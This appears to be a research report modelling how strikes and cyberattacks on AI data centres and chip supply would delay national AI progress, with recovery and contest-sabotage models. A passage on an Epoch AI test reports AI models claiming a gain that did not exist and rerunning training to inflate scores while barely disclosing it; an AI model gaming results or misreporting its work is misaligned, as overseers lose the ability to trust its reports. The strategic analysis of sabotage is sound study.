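Neither the Gulf strikes nor the Yandex strikes hit a frontier training run. A frontier developer would probably keep better backups than the average cloud customer, but it would find it much harder to move its work elsewhere. An ordinary business needs only a few servers in another region, while a developer that loses 100,000 connected chips needs another 100,000, which their owners are probably already using.

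### Replacing a cluster

A data centre needs chips, a building, cooling and a power supply, and an attack may destroy only some of these. In a financial model from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American foreign-policy think tank, computing equipment accounts for the large majority of a data centre's capital cost. If a fire ruins the chips but spares the building, the owner therefore loses most of its investment, but can install new chips as soon as it gets them. If the chips survive but the site doesn't, as Yandex says happened to its supercomputers, the owner keeps most of its investment but has to find somewhere with enough power to run them.

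In the Carnegie Endowment's model, a one-year delay costs the owner of an American data centre more than a doubling of electricity prices would, and about three times as much as moderate tariffs on its servers. A victim would therefore have good reason to pay well above the usual price for a half-finished site or someone else's place in the queue for chips.

Paying more gets one company its chips sooner, but it doesn't increase the number of chips factories make that year. If the factories already sell everything they produce, each replacement chip comes out of another buyer's order. A single rich company might recover within months by paying more. A country that lost most of its compute would need a large part of the world's new supply, and a country under sanctions might not be able to buy chips at any reasonable price. Because of sanctions, the specialists thought Yandex would need years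 to replace its chips, while a company with normal access to suppliers might need months.

### A model of strikes on a whole country

A quantitative model from 2026 estimates how much the destruction of compute would delay superintelligence in the United States and China. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a milestone, such as a superhuman AI researcher or superintelligence, and the amount of effective compute that a developer would need to reach it.
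2. Forecast how much compute each country will have if nobody attacks. The model takes global growth from an existing forecast and bases the national shares on data about chips and clusters. China starts with about 14% of the world's AI compute. This falls to 9% by the time of the strike, on the assumption that the United States partly closes off imports, smuggling and remote access.
3. Use the AI Futures Project's model of software progress to work out how quickly methods improve with that much compute.
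4. Remove the compute that the attack destroys, repeat the calculation, and compare the dates on which the two versions reach the milestone.

Because of the third step, an attack on hardware slows the search for better methods as well as training.

The simplest attack in the model happens once and destroys between 50% and 90% of a country's installed compute. Even losing 90% has very little effect on the date of the milestone, because so much new compute arrives afterwards.

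A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a country's compute grows by a factor *g* each year, an attack destroys a share *s* of it, and all new chips still arrive on schedule. After *t* years,

share of undisturbed compute = 1 − *s*/*g*<sup>*t*</sup>

The table assumes, for illustration, that compute triples each year. "Months behind" is how many months earlier the country would have had the same amount of compute without the attack.

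| Time since the attack | Share left after losing 50% | Months behind | Share left after losing 90% | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 50% | 8 | 10% | 25 |
| 6 months | 71% | 4 | 48% | 8 |
| 1 year | 83% | 2 | 70% | 4 |
| 2 years | 94% | under 1 | 90% | 1 |

Two years after losing nine-tenths of its computers, this country is only about a month behind, even though it has repaired none of the damaged sites. It recovers because the chips it was already planning to add far outnumber those it lost. An attack of a given size therefore does less lasting harm when compute is growing quickly.

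### Attacks on the supply of new chips

An attacker could instead target chip production. We extend the same illustrative calculation to an attack that removes 90% of the new compute that would have arrived and keeps the factories out of action for the whole period. The peak delay is nearly ten times as long as that from a single strike on installed compute.

| Attack | Share left after 1 year | Months behind | Share left after 2 years | Months behind |
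|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy 90% of installed compute once | 70% | 4 | 90% | 1 |
| Cut new supply by 90% | 40% | 10 | 20% | 18 |
| Do both | 10% | 25 | 10% | 25 |
| Do both, then destroy 90% of new compute as it arrives | 4% | 35 | 2% | 43 |

A country catches up after a single strike on its computers, but if an attack shuts down the factories that supply them, it keeps falling further behind until the factories are running again.

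But an attack on supply has to come early. Most of the compute needed to reach a milestone two years away does not exist yet, but if the milestone is three months away, most of the chips are already installed. In this example, the country would then still have 78% of its planned compute on the milestone date. In the 2026 model, the delay from attacking production also levels off, at about the time when powerful AI systems would give a government clear evidence that it had something to fear.

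Combining the two attacks does not raise the model's peak delay by much, but the combined attack stays effective for longer. A country that has lost most of its installed compute depends more on new chips, so cutting off the supply still hurts it late in the race.

The longest delays come from continuing destruction. In this scenario, the attacker destroys 90% of installed compute, attacks production, and then destroys 90% of the new compute that comes online each month. This would be extremely hard to sustain because it amounts to a permanent air campaign against another country's industry. Ukraine has done part of this on a small scale. A few days after the Yandex strikes, it also hit a data centre that Russia's largest bank was still building, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

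In the model, extensive attacks cause a delay of roughly one to five years. If the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is at most three years in every scenario. By then AI systems do much of the research, and methods improve so quickly that even a badly damaged country needs far fewer chips than it would have needed a year earlier. On this model, destroying compute can delay a determined state but not stop it, which matters for MAIM.

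These delays are far longer than the two or three days estimated for Anthropic's postponed run, because the country in these scenarios loses most of its chips and much of its research capacity.

### Pooling the compute that survives

The victim can also reassign its surviving computers. In the model, the government gives the leading developer 90% of the country's remaining compute and of any built later, and the developer uses all of it for AI research and development. This nearly cancels the delay from a combined strike on installed compute and chip production.

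It works because the leading developer normally has only part of the country's compute and uses a good deal of that to serve customers. The model puts the customers' share at 37% before the attack. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader has a quarter of the national total:

leader's R&D compute before the attack = 25% × 63% ≈ 16% of the national total

leader's R&D compute after pooling = 90% × the share that survives

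If 17.5% of the country's compute survived, the leading developer would have as much R&D compute as it did the day before the attack. An attacker would have to destroy more than 82.5% before the developer had less. Destroying 90% would leave it with 57% of its earlier R&D compute.

Pooling can leave the leading AI project with more compute than if nobody had attacked. In the example where supply falls by 90% and installed compute survives, the country has 20% of its planned compute after two years. The leading project gets nine-tenths of that, or 18% of the planned total, compared with the 16% it would have had in peacetime. The 2026 model gives a similar result for some of the lighter attacks, so a country that blockaded its rival's chip supply could speed up the rival's leading project.

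*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also argues that the concentration of chips matters more than the national total. It suggests that China, with 4.6 million AI chips to the United States' 14.3 million, could still match leading American training runs of about 100,000 chips. If a country with 4.6 million chips lost 90% of them, it would have 460,000 left, enough for several runs of that size. Those figures are already old, however. The largest data centre now has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, so a frontier run today might need most of the remaining 460,000 chips.

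A government would probably take longer to pool chips than the model assumes. The chips are spread across hundreds of buildings and belong to many owners, and connecting them for one large run is much harder than changing who is allowed to use them. Scattered chips are more useful for experiments, generating training data and running AI researchers, which all divide easily into separate jobs. Pooling would therefore restore research sooner than it restored large pre-training runs.

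It would also deprive hospitals, banks and other companies of AI services they rely on, and developers of the revenue that pays for new chips. A government might accept this in a war, but it would presumably hesitate after a limited strike that left most of the country's computers running.

### If the money dries up

The model assumes that the victim's government spends whatever it takes to keep construction on its original schedule. Its author acknowledges that private investors and insurers might withdraw after an attack and the government might not make up the difference.

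The assumption that the country keeps adding chips as planned matters more than the size of the first strike. In the illustrative example, a country that loses 90% of its compute is back to 70% of its planned level after one year and 90% after two. But suppose the attack also frightened investors, and the country then added only as many chips each year as would have doubled its stock without the attack, instead of tripling it. It would have 37% of its planned level after one year and 34% after two, and would keep falling further behind.

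Amazon said in 2026 that it remains committed to the Gulf, but the Council on Foreign Relations notes that a planned AI campus in the UAE, one of the largest in the world, is reportedly under review. These decisions concern only one dangerous region, and a company that leaves it can build in Louisiana instead. Attacks on the American mainland might leave investors with nowhere they considered safe.

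### If software progress slows

The model allows for slower research when chips are scarce, but it is hard to know how much slower. Suppose a milestone is one year away, compute triples each year and methods become ten times as efficient. A combined attack then leaves the country with 10% of its planned compute until it reaches the milestone. The delay depends heavily on what happens to research:

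| Pace of software progress after the attack | Delay to the milestone |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8 months |
| 35% of normal | 2 years |
| 10% of normal | 3.3 years |

The middle row uses Greenblatt's formula for a full staff with a tenth of its compute. In the bottom row, AI systems running on the same chips do all the research, so research slows in proportion to the compute lost. As developers automate their work, their situation is shifting from the case in the middle row towards the one in the bottom row.

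If the government pooled the surviving compute, the leader would have 57% of its planned R&D compute instead of 10%. By Greenblatt's formula, this would cut the delay from two years to between four and five months. The calculation is crude, but it shows that pooling can prevent most of the delay from a very large strike.

The 2026 model may also understate the delay because it applies the same gain from better methods at every scale. If the gains depend on large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a country left with a tenth of its chips keeps less than a tenth of its effective compute.

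The AI Futures Project failed to foresee how fast progress would be in late 2026, which is another reason for caution. Faster software progress could make the strike model's delays too long, because a damaged country would need fewer chips to reach the milestone. It could also make them too short if the extra speed comes from AI researchers who need the same chips. One to five years is a rough range without better evidence on how much research depends on compute.

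All of this assumes the code, data and weights survive. The losses at Amazon and Yandex suggest they will if someone has kept copies far enough away. A strike on dozens of sites would put those copies at much greater risk than a strike on three, since it might also hit the backup sites.

### If people are hurt or leave

The model assumes an attack destroys only computers, which may be realistic for a small attack. The first strike on Yandex stopped all work at the site but injured nobody, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). AI researchers rarely work in the same building as their chips, but the technicians who keep the clusters running do. A developer would need those technicians even more while it was rebuilding.

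The assumption that knowledge and people survive is less plausible for the largest attacks in the model. Hitting dozens of sites in a country the size of the United States or China would mean a major war, in which researchers might be killed or conscripted, or might emigrate. New chips would not make up for their loss, just as new buildings did not make up for the loss of scientists in the German departments that Waldinger studied. Even before the drones reached Yandex, Russia's AI industry had lost many engineers who left after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

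## When does a delay become a lasting loss?

Even if a developer keeps all its people, code and weights, it may never reach the position it would have had without the attack. A rival may gain a permanent advantage while the developer is recovering, or new attacks may come before it has repaired the damage from the last one. Investors and staff may lose patience. AI systems also do a growing share of AI research, and they can't run without chips.

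### A race that ends first

A delay becomes a lasting loss if another state uses its lead to gain an advantage that catching up can't reverse. MAIM is based on the fear that the first state with superintelligence could use it to disarm its rivals, perhaps by finding a defence against their nuclear weapons. A rival that reached the same capability three months later would then be too late, even if it had fully recovered from the attack.

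The damage from a delay depends on how close the race is. Suppose two developers can predict the gap between their finishing dates only to within a standard deviation of four months.

| Expected position without an attack | Chance of finishing first | Chance after a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months ahead | 99.9% | 99% |
| 3 months ahead | 77% | 50% |
| Level | 50% | 23% |
| 12 months behind | 0.1% | almost none |

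The same delay causes a loss of 27 percentage points in a close race and about one point when the leader is a year ahead. If Amodei is right that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, they are in the middle rows.

Being first does not always stop others from catching up, though. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but the Soviet Union still built its own. Anyone who expects AI to be different has to explain how the winner would stop everyone else in the months before they caught up. Superintelligence might make that possible, but there is no precedent, so a modeller more or less has to assume the answer.

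### Progress that feeds on itself

A lead of a few months is more likely to be decisive if AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Suppose an attack stops all of a developer's work for three months. The developer was advancing by one level a month when the attack began, and without the attack its pace would have doubled every six months as AI took over more of the research. A year after the attack began, the developer is 10 levels below where it would have been, and after two years it is 41 levels below. At a steady pace of one level a month, it would be three levels below on both dates.

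The delay doesn't grow in this example. The developer goes through the same acceleration and reaches every level three months late. Self-reinforcing progress therefore turns a delay into lasting harm mainly when the gap on a particular date matters, as it would in a war. The delay would grow only if the attack also weakened the acceleration, for instance by destroying the chips that run the AI systems doing the research.

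The best evidence that such an acceleration has begun is METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It estimates that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has recently been twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

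The estimate is rough. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), so outsiders can't check the finding that matters most here.

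Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be helping individual researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

1. Effective compute grows through better methods and through more training compute. If the growth of training compute hasn't sped up, methods must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for overall progress to double. She widens this to 2 to 3 times because the estimates are uncertain.
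2. Finding better methods takes labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, the speed-up in methods is the square root of the increase in labour. AI must therefore have multiplied the researchers' work by about 4 to 9.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. To sustain the new pace after several months, the multiplier has to be higher still, maybe 10.

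Anthropic's staff informally put the multiplier at about 12, which is surprisingly close.

Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her third step also gives a reason to doubt this. New ideas get harder to find, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice its old pace. If it grows too slowly to offset that difficulty, progress slows again.

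Experts already disagreed before METR's assessment. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by the Georgetown University think tank, describes some observers who expected full automation and rapid acceleration. Others saw AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. A doubling of the pace is hard to reconcile with the second view, but it does not show that the pace will keep rising.

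Tadepalli disputes how much of the doubling comes from AI. He argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Once he accounts for that extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but compute for experiments is separate. If Tadepalli is right, AI progress speeds up further progress less than METR's figure suggests and depends more on chips, which an attack can destroy.

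### Repeated attacks

Victims of cyberattacks can usually restore their systems from backups, so the damage is rarely permanent. In *The End of the Gray Zone?*, a paper for a conference at MIT and Harvard, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue that AI could make such damage permanent in effect. They reason that if AI systems produce new attacks faster than people can repair the damage, the backlog will grow and the victim will never get back to normal. They also warn that an attacker with long-term access could corrupt the backups, so that restoring from them would bring back a compromised system.

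A developer would lose a lot of working time long before it reached that point. Suppose every attack stops its work for ten days. With one attack every 60 days, it keeps 83% of its working time. With one every 30 days, it keeps 67% and falls about four months further behind each year, even though it repairs all the damage each time. With one every ten days, it gets nothing done.

But a cyberattack usually relies on a weakness that the victim fixes afterwards, so the next attack should be harder. Suppose the first attack comes after one month, each later attack takes twice as long to prepare as the one before, and each destroys 10 days of work. The developer then suffers five attacks in 31 months and loses 50 days. If attacks came every month, it would lose 310 days. Whether the delay levels off or keeps growing depends on how fast the attacker can find new weaknesses.

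Bahrami and colleagues reply that AI can keep finding software flaws, so losing any one does the attacker little harm. They acknowledge that AI also helps defenders. In the 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 86% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in critical software, up from 37% a year earlier, and patched 68% of the total. Bahrami and colleagues still expect attackers to keep the advantage for now, because an attacker needs only one way in and rules on procurement and compliance slow defenders.

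The first reason applies to everyone, but the second applies better to a hospital or a small power company than to a frontier AI developer, which has some of the world's best models for finding flaws in its own code and the money to fix them.

Actual campaigns have been much slower than the paper's argument requires. Bahrami and colleagues describe an attack that disabled about 80% of Iran's fuel stations in October 2021. Another disabled about 70% in December 2023, after Iran had had two years to strengthen its defences, so fixing one weakness did not make the network safe. But the stations were working again in far less time than the two years between the attacks. Ukraine also recovered quickly from the cyberattacks that accompanied Russia's 2022 invasion. The paper acknowledges that public sources contain no complete example of a strategic cyber campaign that relies on AI.

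Physical attacks may be easier to repeat, since rebuilding a data centre doesn't protect it from drones. Yandex needed about three weeks to restore its key functions after three strikes in four nights. If a similar series came every month and recovery took as long each time, those functions would be impaired for most of the year. The attacker would have to keep striking for as long as it wanted the delay to last, and the victim would presumably defend its machines better or move them, as Yandex did with its supercomputers.

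### Money and staff

A developer can repair everything an attack damaged and still progress more slowly than before if investors or insurers withdraw. Leading developers are particularly exposed because they have expanded so quickly. They have been able to add compute faster than the rest of the world, which Epoch AI attributes to rapid growth in their revenue and funding. A developer that could no longer raise money on the same terms would lose that advantage even if it kept all its chips.

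A victim can also lose staff to its rivals. Suppose two developers have equal staff and compute, and a fifth of one developer's researchers move to the other. By Greenblatt's formula, the victim's software progress slows to 88% of its former pace and the rival's rises to 111%. The gap between them then widens each year by nearly three months of normal software progress. This estimate treats all researchers as equally valuable, so the damage would be greater if the best ones left first.

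A developer that is attacked won't necessarily lose its funding or its staff. A government may take a rival state's attack as a sign that the work is valuable, and replace private investment with public money. Staff may stay out of loyalty, or because they own shares that will be worth more if the company recovers. The evidence so far concerns attacks in the Gulf and Russia, where investors and engineers had other reasons to leave, so we can't tell from it how investors and engineers would react to an attack on a developer in California.

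Departures of human staff would also matter less if AI did most of the research.

### AI researchers need the chips

A human researcher whose computers have burned down can still think, read old results and explain an idea to a colleague. An AI researcher needs chips to do any of this. If its weights survive in a backup but the chips are destroyed, the developer still has the knowledge stored in the weights but can't put the AI to work.

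In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expects the current trend, "given enough compute", to lead to AI that can develop its own successor without people. It adds that this hasn't happened yet and is not inevitable. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

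Greenblatt's formula can show how much more a loss of chips slows research as AI does more of the work. The table assumes that the developer keeps all its people and that the loss falls equally on experiments and on the AI systems that help with research. The last column uses Cotra's multiplier of 10.

| R&D chips lost | Pace of software progress if people do all the research | If AI doubles people's work | If AI multiplies it tenfold |
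|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 93% | 91% |
| 50% | 73% | 62% | 53% |
| 90% | 35% | 26% | 14% |

Losing a tenth of the chips is a minor setback in every case. Relying on AI makes a large difference only after very heavy losses, when a developer that relies on it progresses less than half as fast as one that doesn't.

The developer can reduce the slowdown by giving its AI researchers priority over experiments. Suppose the AI researchers need about 12% of its original research compute, the share that AI-driven research took at Anthropic in July 2026. A developer that lost half its chips could keep all its AI researchers running and cut only the experiments, which would raise its pace from 53% to 69%. After a loss of 90%, the remaining chips can't run all the AI researchers and also support experiments, and even the best split raises the pace only from 14% to 18%.

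The developer can also run the surviving weights on rented chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so most AI compute is outside any one company. Chips to rent may become harder to find, because Epoch AI thinks the leading developers' share could grow a lot within a few years. Renting also risks exposing a secret model, because the developer would have to put readable weights on machines it doesn't control, soon after an attack had shown that somebody was targeting it.

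Automated research makes recovery easier in one respect. Human skill is hard to copy and can fade without practice, but a saved AI researcher loses no knowledge or skill in storage. Once the chips are ready, the developer can run thousands of copies without recruiting or training anyone.

#### How much of the talent is artificial so far?

A test by Epoch AI suggests that AI is still a long way from replacing human researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a new post-training method. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced this method.

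GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying existing methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model claimed it did. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their scores look better, and they disclosed this briefly or not at all in their write-ups.

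Newer models still didn't fully match the paper, even though their training data probably included it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by rebuilding part of the human method. Fable 5.1 tried to do the same but stopped after several failed experiments. So part of the difficulty was in making the idea work.

These results are compatible with METR's. METR estimated how fast a whole company improves when people direct its AI systems and check their work, while Epoch AI tested whether AI could do a complete project alone. AI could double a company's pace by writing code and running experiments for people who choose the ideas. Epoch AI's test covers only one method, and both companies have since released stronger models.

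For now, the people who survive an attack have judgment that the backups don't contain. They choose which ideas to pursue, and they can tell when an AI system has presented a failure as a success. But they rely on AI for much of their speed, so a developer that lost most of its chips tomorrow would probably fall back towards the pace of a few years ago, though it could still do research. If AI later does the choosing and checking as well, the same loss could nearly halt research until new chips arrived.

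### Faster research works both ways

The speed-up that makes a delay more damaging can also make it shorter. In the earlier example, an attack wipes out a 90-day run on day 60, and the rerun finishes about 35 days late if methods become ten times as efficient in a year. If they become a hundred times as efficient, the rerun finishes about 15 days late.

Each day of delay loses more progress at the faster rate, but the developer can still lose less overall. If it never made up the 35 days, it would have about 1.5 times less effective compute than without the attack. With the faster methods and a 15-day delay, it would have about 1.3 times less. These estimates assume that training compute grows fivefold a year in both cases. The acceleration helps the developer here because its human and AI researchers keep working throughout.

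The result reverses if the attack also stops the research. A 30-day halt to all work leaves the developer with about 1.4 times less effective compute at the slower rate and 1.7 times less at the faster one. As AI takes over research, an attack on hardware becomes more likely to stop the research too, because the AI systems that would have found better methods run on the machines it shuts down.

Repeated attacks make this worse. If a developer relies on AI to find and fix weaknesses in its software, each shutdown can also slow the repairs meant to prevent the next one. A second site with enough chips to run the developer's AI researchers could prevent much of this harm, even if the site were far too small to train a frontier model.

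## How does recovery change the return on sabotage in a contest model?

A company or state that wants to win a race can spend money on its own project or on damaging a rival's. Economists compare the two with contest models, in which the loser doesn't get its money back. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) calls the first kind of spending "effort" and the second "sabotage". One example of sabotage in the paper is a cash-register company in the 1890s that sent salesmen to follow its rivals' salesmen from shop to shop and talk customers into cancelling their orders.

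In most of these models, the damage lasts until somebody wins the prize. An AI developer usually recovers at least partly, so the models overstate the return on sabotage unless the race ends soon after the attack.

### The basic formula

The simplest contest success function, the formula that turns the rivals' strengths into chances of winning, is

chance of winning = own strength ÷ (own strength + rival's strength)

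Two equally strong rivals each have a 50% chance of winning. Only the ratio of their strengths matters, so if both double their strength, their chances stay the same. Cutting the rival's strength therefore has the same effect on those chances as increasing one's own by some amount.

| Cut in rival's strength | Rise in own strength with the same effect | Chance of winning, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
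| 1% | 1% | 50.3% |
| 10% | 11% | 52.6% |
| 27% | 37% | 57.8% |
| 50% | 100% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 900% | 90.9% |

Cutting a rival's strength by a small percentage improves a developer's odds about as much as raising its own strength by the same percentage. With large percentages, sabotage is far more powerful. Destroying 90% of a rival's strength improves the odds as much as becoming ten times as strong, which few developers could do.

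The formula also implies that sabotage is worth most in a close race. A 10% cut in the rival's strength adds 2.6 percentage points to the attacker's chance of winning if the two are equal, but only 0.9 points if the attacker already has a 90% chance. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect*, likewise find that sabotage can be more intense when two players are close in productivity. Some evidence of this comes from British horse racing, where jockeys interfere with each other more often in handicap races, which give better horses more weight to carry to even up the field.

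How much a player spends on sabotage depends on the prize and the cost. In the survey's general model, a player keeps adding sabotage until

rise in chance of winning × (winner's prize − loser's prize) = cost of the last unit of sabotage

The need to hide sabotage and the risk of punishment both reduce its return. The difference between the winner's and loser's prizes depends on what happens to the loser. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states that each choose to race to superintelligence or pause, includes an outcome in which the rival wins but the losing state stays safe. A state that expects that outcome has much less reason to commit sabotage than one that expects to be disarmed.

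#### More than two rivals

In *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, Konrad (2000) studied lobbyists who can promote their own case or undermine a particular competitor's. He concluded that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon, because a lobbyist who weakens one competitor also helps all the others.

Suppose five equal developers each have a 20% chance of winning. If one of them makes itself 10% stronger, its chance rises to 21.6%. If it instead weakens one rival by 10%, its chance rises to 20.4%, and so does the chance of each of the three developers that did nothing. For small changes, sabotage raises a developer's chance a quarter as much as effort does, or 1/(*n* − 1) as much among *n* equal developers.

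If the race is between the United States and China, the two-player formula applies and sabotage looks attractive, but if it is among five or six companies, most of the benefit goes to bystanders. The remaining calculations use two players, the case most favourable to sabotage.

### Models in which nothing heals

Amegashie (2013), an earlier overview also called *Sabotage in Contests*, gives a version of the formula in which each player's strength is its own effort minus the other's sabotage. Both players choose effort and sabotage once, and then one of them wins, so the victim has no time to repair anything. That simplification is reasonable for a football match, where a fouled player can't get the lost chance back.

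In a closely related model, Amegashie shows that sabotage crowds out useful work. Two identical players use the same total resources whether or not sabotage is possible, so each unit they put into sabotage is one less unit of effort. This result depends on a unit of sabotage taking the same resources and having the same effect as a unit of effort. If the victim recovered even slightly before the contest ended, while the gains from effort lasted, sabotage would always be less effective than the same amount of effort, and neither player would use it.

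Real attackers don't face such an all-or-nothing choice, because some sabotage is probably much cheaper than the effort that would have the same effect. *Cyber Technology and the Arms Race* (Kanniainen 2018) assumes that the first units of a cyber programme cost almost nothing and that later ones cost steadily more. With such costs, faster recovery reduces spending on sabotage without eliminating it.

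#### A cyberattack before a war

Kanniainen's model is the closest of these to an attack on an AI developer. Two countries first invest in conventional arms and in a cyber programme. Each then learns privately whether its programme has worked. A country whose programme has worked can strike, and a conventional war follows. A cyberattack can't win the war by itself, but it leaves the victim with

arms left = arms × (1 − damage)

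If the countries have equal arms and only one of them can strike, the attacker's chance of winning is 1 ÷ (2 − damage). With 90% damage, that is 91%. The model assumes that the victim repairs nothing between the cyberattack and the war. This is reasonable if the war starts the next morning, but much less so if the "war" is an AI race that continues for another year and a half.

Kanniainen emphasises that cyber spending has increasing returns. If each unit of spending destroys another tenth of the enemy's original arms, the first unit adds 2.6 percentage points to the attacker's chance of winning and the ninth adds 7.6. Spending on conventional arms has diminishing returns, so in the model a country has a strong incentive to build a very large cyber programme.

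This result comes from the assumption that the ninth tenth is as easy to destroy as the first. If each unit instead destroyed a tenth of what was left, the ninth unit would add only 2.2 points. The second assumption seems more realistic for AI hardware, since an attacker would presumably start with the largest and least protected sites. For saved models, the first assumption may be closer to the truth, or even too weak, because the victim loses nothing until the last copy is gone.

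Increasing returns also stop once the attacker has destroyed everything that is vulnerable. In one version of Kanniainen's model, cyber weapons are cheap enough for a country to destroy all of its enemy's arms and become a "ruling superpower" with a tiny army. But if only 30% of a rival is vulnerable, sabotage can never raise the attacker's chance of winning above 59%, however much it spends.

#### One-shot games and tournaments

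*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), from the think tank RAND, models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, so mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Later versions of the model add decisive new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, all of which make the competition worse.

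The basic game is played once, so recovery can affect it only through the payoffs. If a modeller sets the payoffs by assuming that sabotage cripples the victim, mutual sabotage follows almost automatically, but it may not follow if the victim will have recovered by the time the damage would matter.

Adding more rounds to a model doesn't necessarily add recovery. *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments* (Gürtler and Münster, 2009) models a contest between three players over two rounds. In each round, a player can take a step forward, which doesn't reduce their payoff, and push one rival a step back, which reduces it slightly. The player furthest ahead at the end wins, and steps lost in the first round are not restored in the second.

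In the final round, the players attack whoever is in front. A player who enters that round one step ahead of two level rivals is sure to lose, because both rivals push it back. If all three start level, they may do no work in the first round to avoid becoming the target. If one player starts a step behind, the other two may attack it in the first round so that it falls too far behind to win. That early attack would be pointless if players regained their lost steps between rounds, but attacks on the leader in the final round would work as well as before.

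*Nice guys don't always finish last* (2020) assumes the opposite. Four players compete in a knockout tournament, and sabotage lowers a rival's performance only in the current match, but a player who loses that match is out. An AI race could work this way if it had several deadlines, such as a funding round or a large government contract, and missing one was enough to eliminate a developer, even one that would later have recovered completely.

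### Adding recovery

Recovery is easy to add to the basic formula. The extension below is an illustration and does not come from the literature. It has four inputs:

- the vulnerable share of the rival's strength
- the fraction of that share which the attack destroys
- the half-life *h*, which is how long the rival takes to repair half of the remaining damage
- the time *T* between the attack and the end of the contest

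The damage that remains at the end, as a share of the rival's undisturbed strength, is then

remaining damage = vulnerable share × fraction destroyed × 2<sup>−*T*/*h*</sup>

and if the two rivals started out equal,

attacker's chance = 1 ÷ (2 − remaining damage)

Suppose an attack can reach 30% of the rival's strength and destroys 90% of that, so the rival loses 27% of its strength at first. The loss has a half-life of six months. The table compares this with an attack that can reach everything.

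| Time from attack to end of contest | Attacker's chance if 30% is vulnerable | Attacker's chance if 100% is vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 91% |
| 3 months | 55% | 73% |
| 6 months | 54% | 65% |
| 12 months | 52% | 56% |
| 18 months | 51% | 53% |

If all the damage were permanent, the chances would stay at 58% and 91%. A model that assumes the rival permanently loses 90% of its strength gives the attacker a 91% chance, when the realistic figure might be 51%. Correcting for either limited reach or recovery alone removes most of the attacker's advantage. With 18 months to go, the odds would be close to even after an attack that could reach everything.

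The six-month half-life is a guess, but a simple calculation for destroyed hardware gives it some support. If the victim's planned chips keep arriving, the half-life of the damage equals the time the victim's compute takes to double. That is 7.6 months if compute triples each year, and just over five months if it grows fivefold.

#### Damage that only partly heals

Some of the damage may be permanent, for instance because a few leading researchers left. Suppose the rival never repairs a fifth of the damage, and the rest has a half-life of six months. After 18 months, the remaining damage is 8% instead of 3%, and two-thirds of it is permanent. The attacker's chance of winning is then 52%.

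In the extreme case, the victim never makes up the delay. If capability doubles every six months, a lasting three-month delay keeps a developer at 71% of the level it would otherwise have reached, which is permanent damage of 29%. The attacker then has a 59% chance of winning, whether the contest ends next week or in three years.

#### How much a lead is worth

Under the basic formula, a player twice as strong as its rival still loses a third of the time, which may overstate the weaker side's chances. In the earlier example of two evenly matched developers, a three-month delay to one raised the other's chance of winning to 77%, well above 59%.

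Amegashie's general version of the formula allows for this, since a modeller can transform the strengths before comparing them. Raising both strengths to the power of 3.5 gives roughly the 77% in that example. The attack that destroys 27% of the rival's strength then gives the attacker a 75% chance of winning if the contest ends at once, and 53% if it ends after 18 months. When a small lead is more decisive, sabotage raises the attacker's chance of winning by more, and the rival's recovery also lowers it by more.

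The choice of measure has a similar effect. If strength means effective compute, the same three-month delay leaves the developer with 38% of its strength, and the attacker's chance of winning in the basic formula is 72% instead of 59%. Choosing a measure of strength therefore also means deciding how much a given lead is worth.

#### When mutual sabotage stops being the equilibrium

Suppose the same numbers apply in a one-shot game like Root's. The prize is worth 100, an attack costs 5, and the contest ends as soon as the players have chosen. The table shows one player's expected payoff.

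| | Rival holds back | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Player attacks | 53 | 45 |
| Player holds back | 50 | 42 |

Attacking is better in both columns, so both players attack and each gets 45. They would both have had 50 if neither had attacked.

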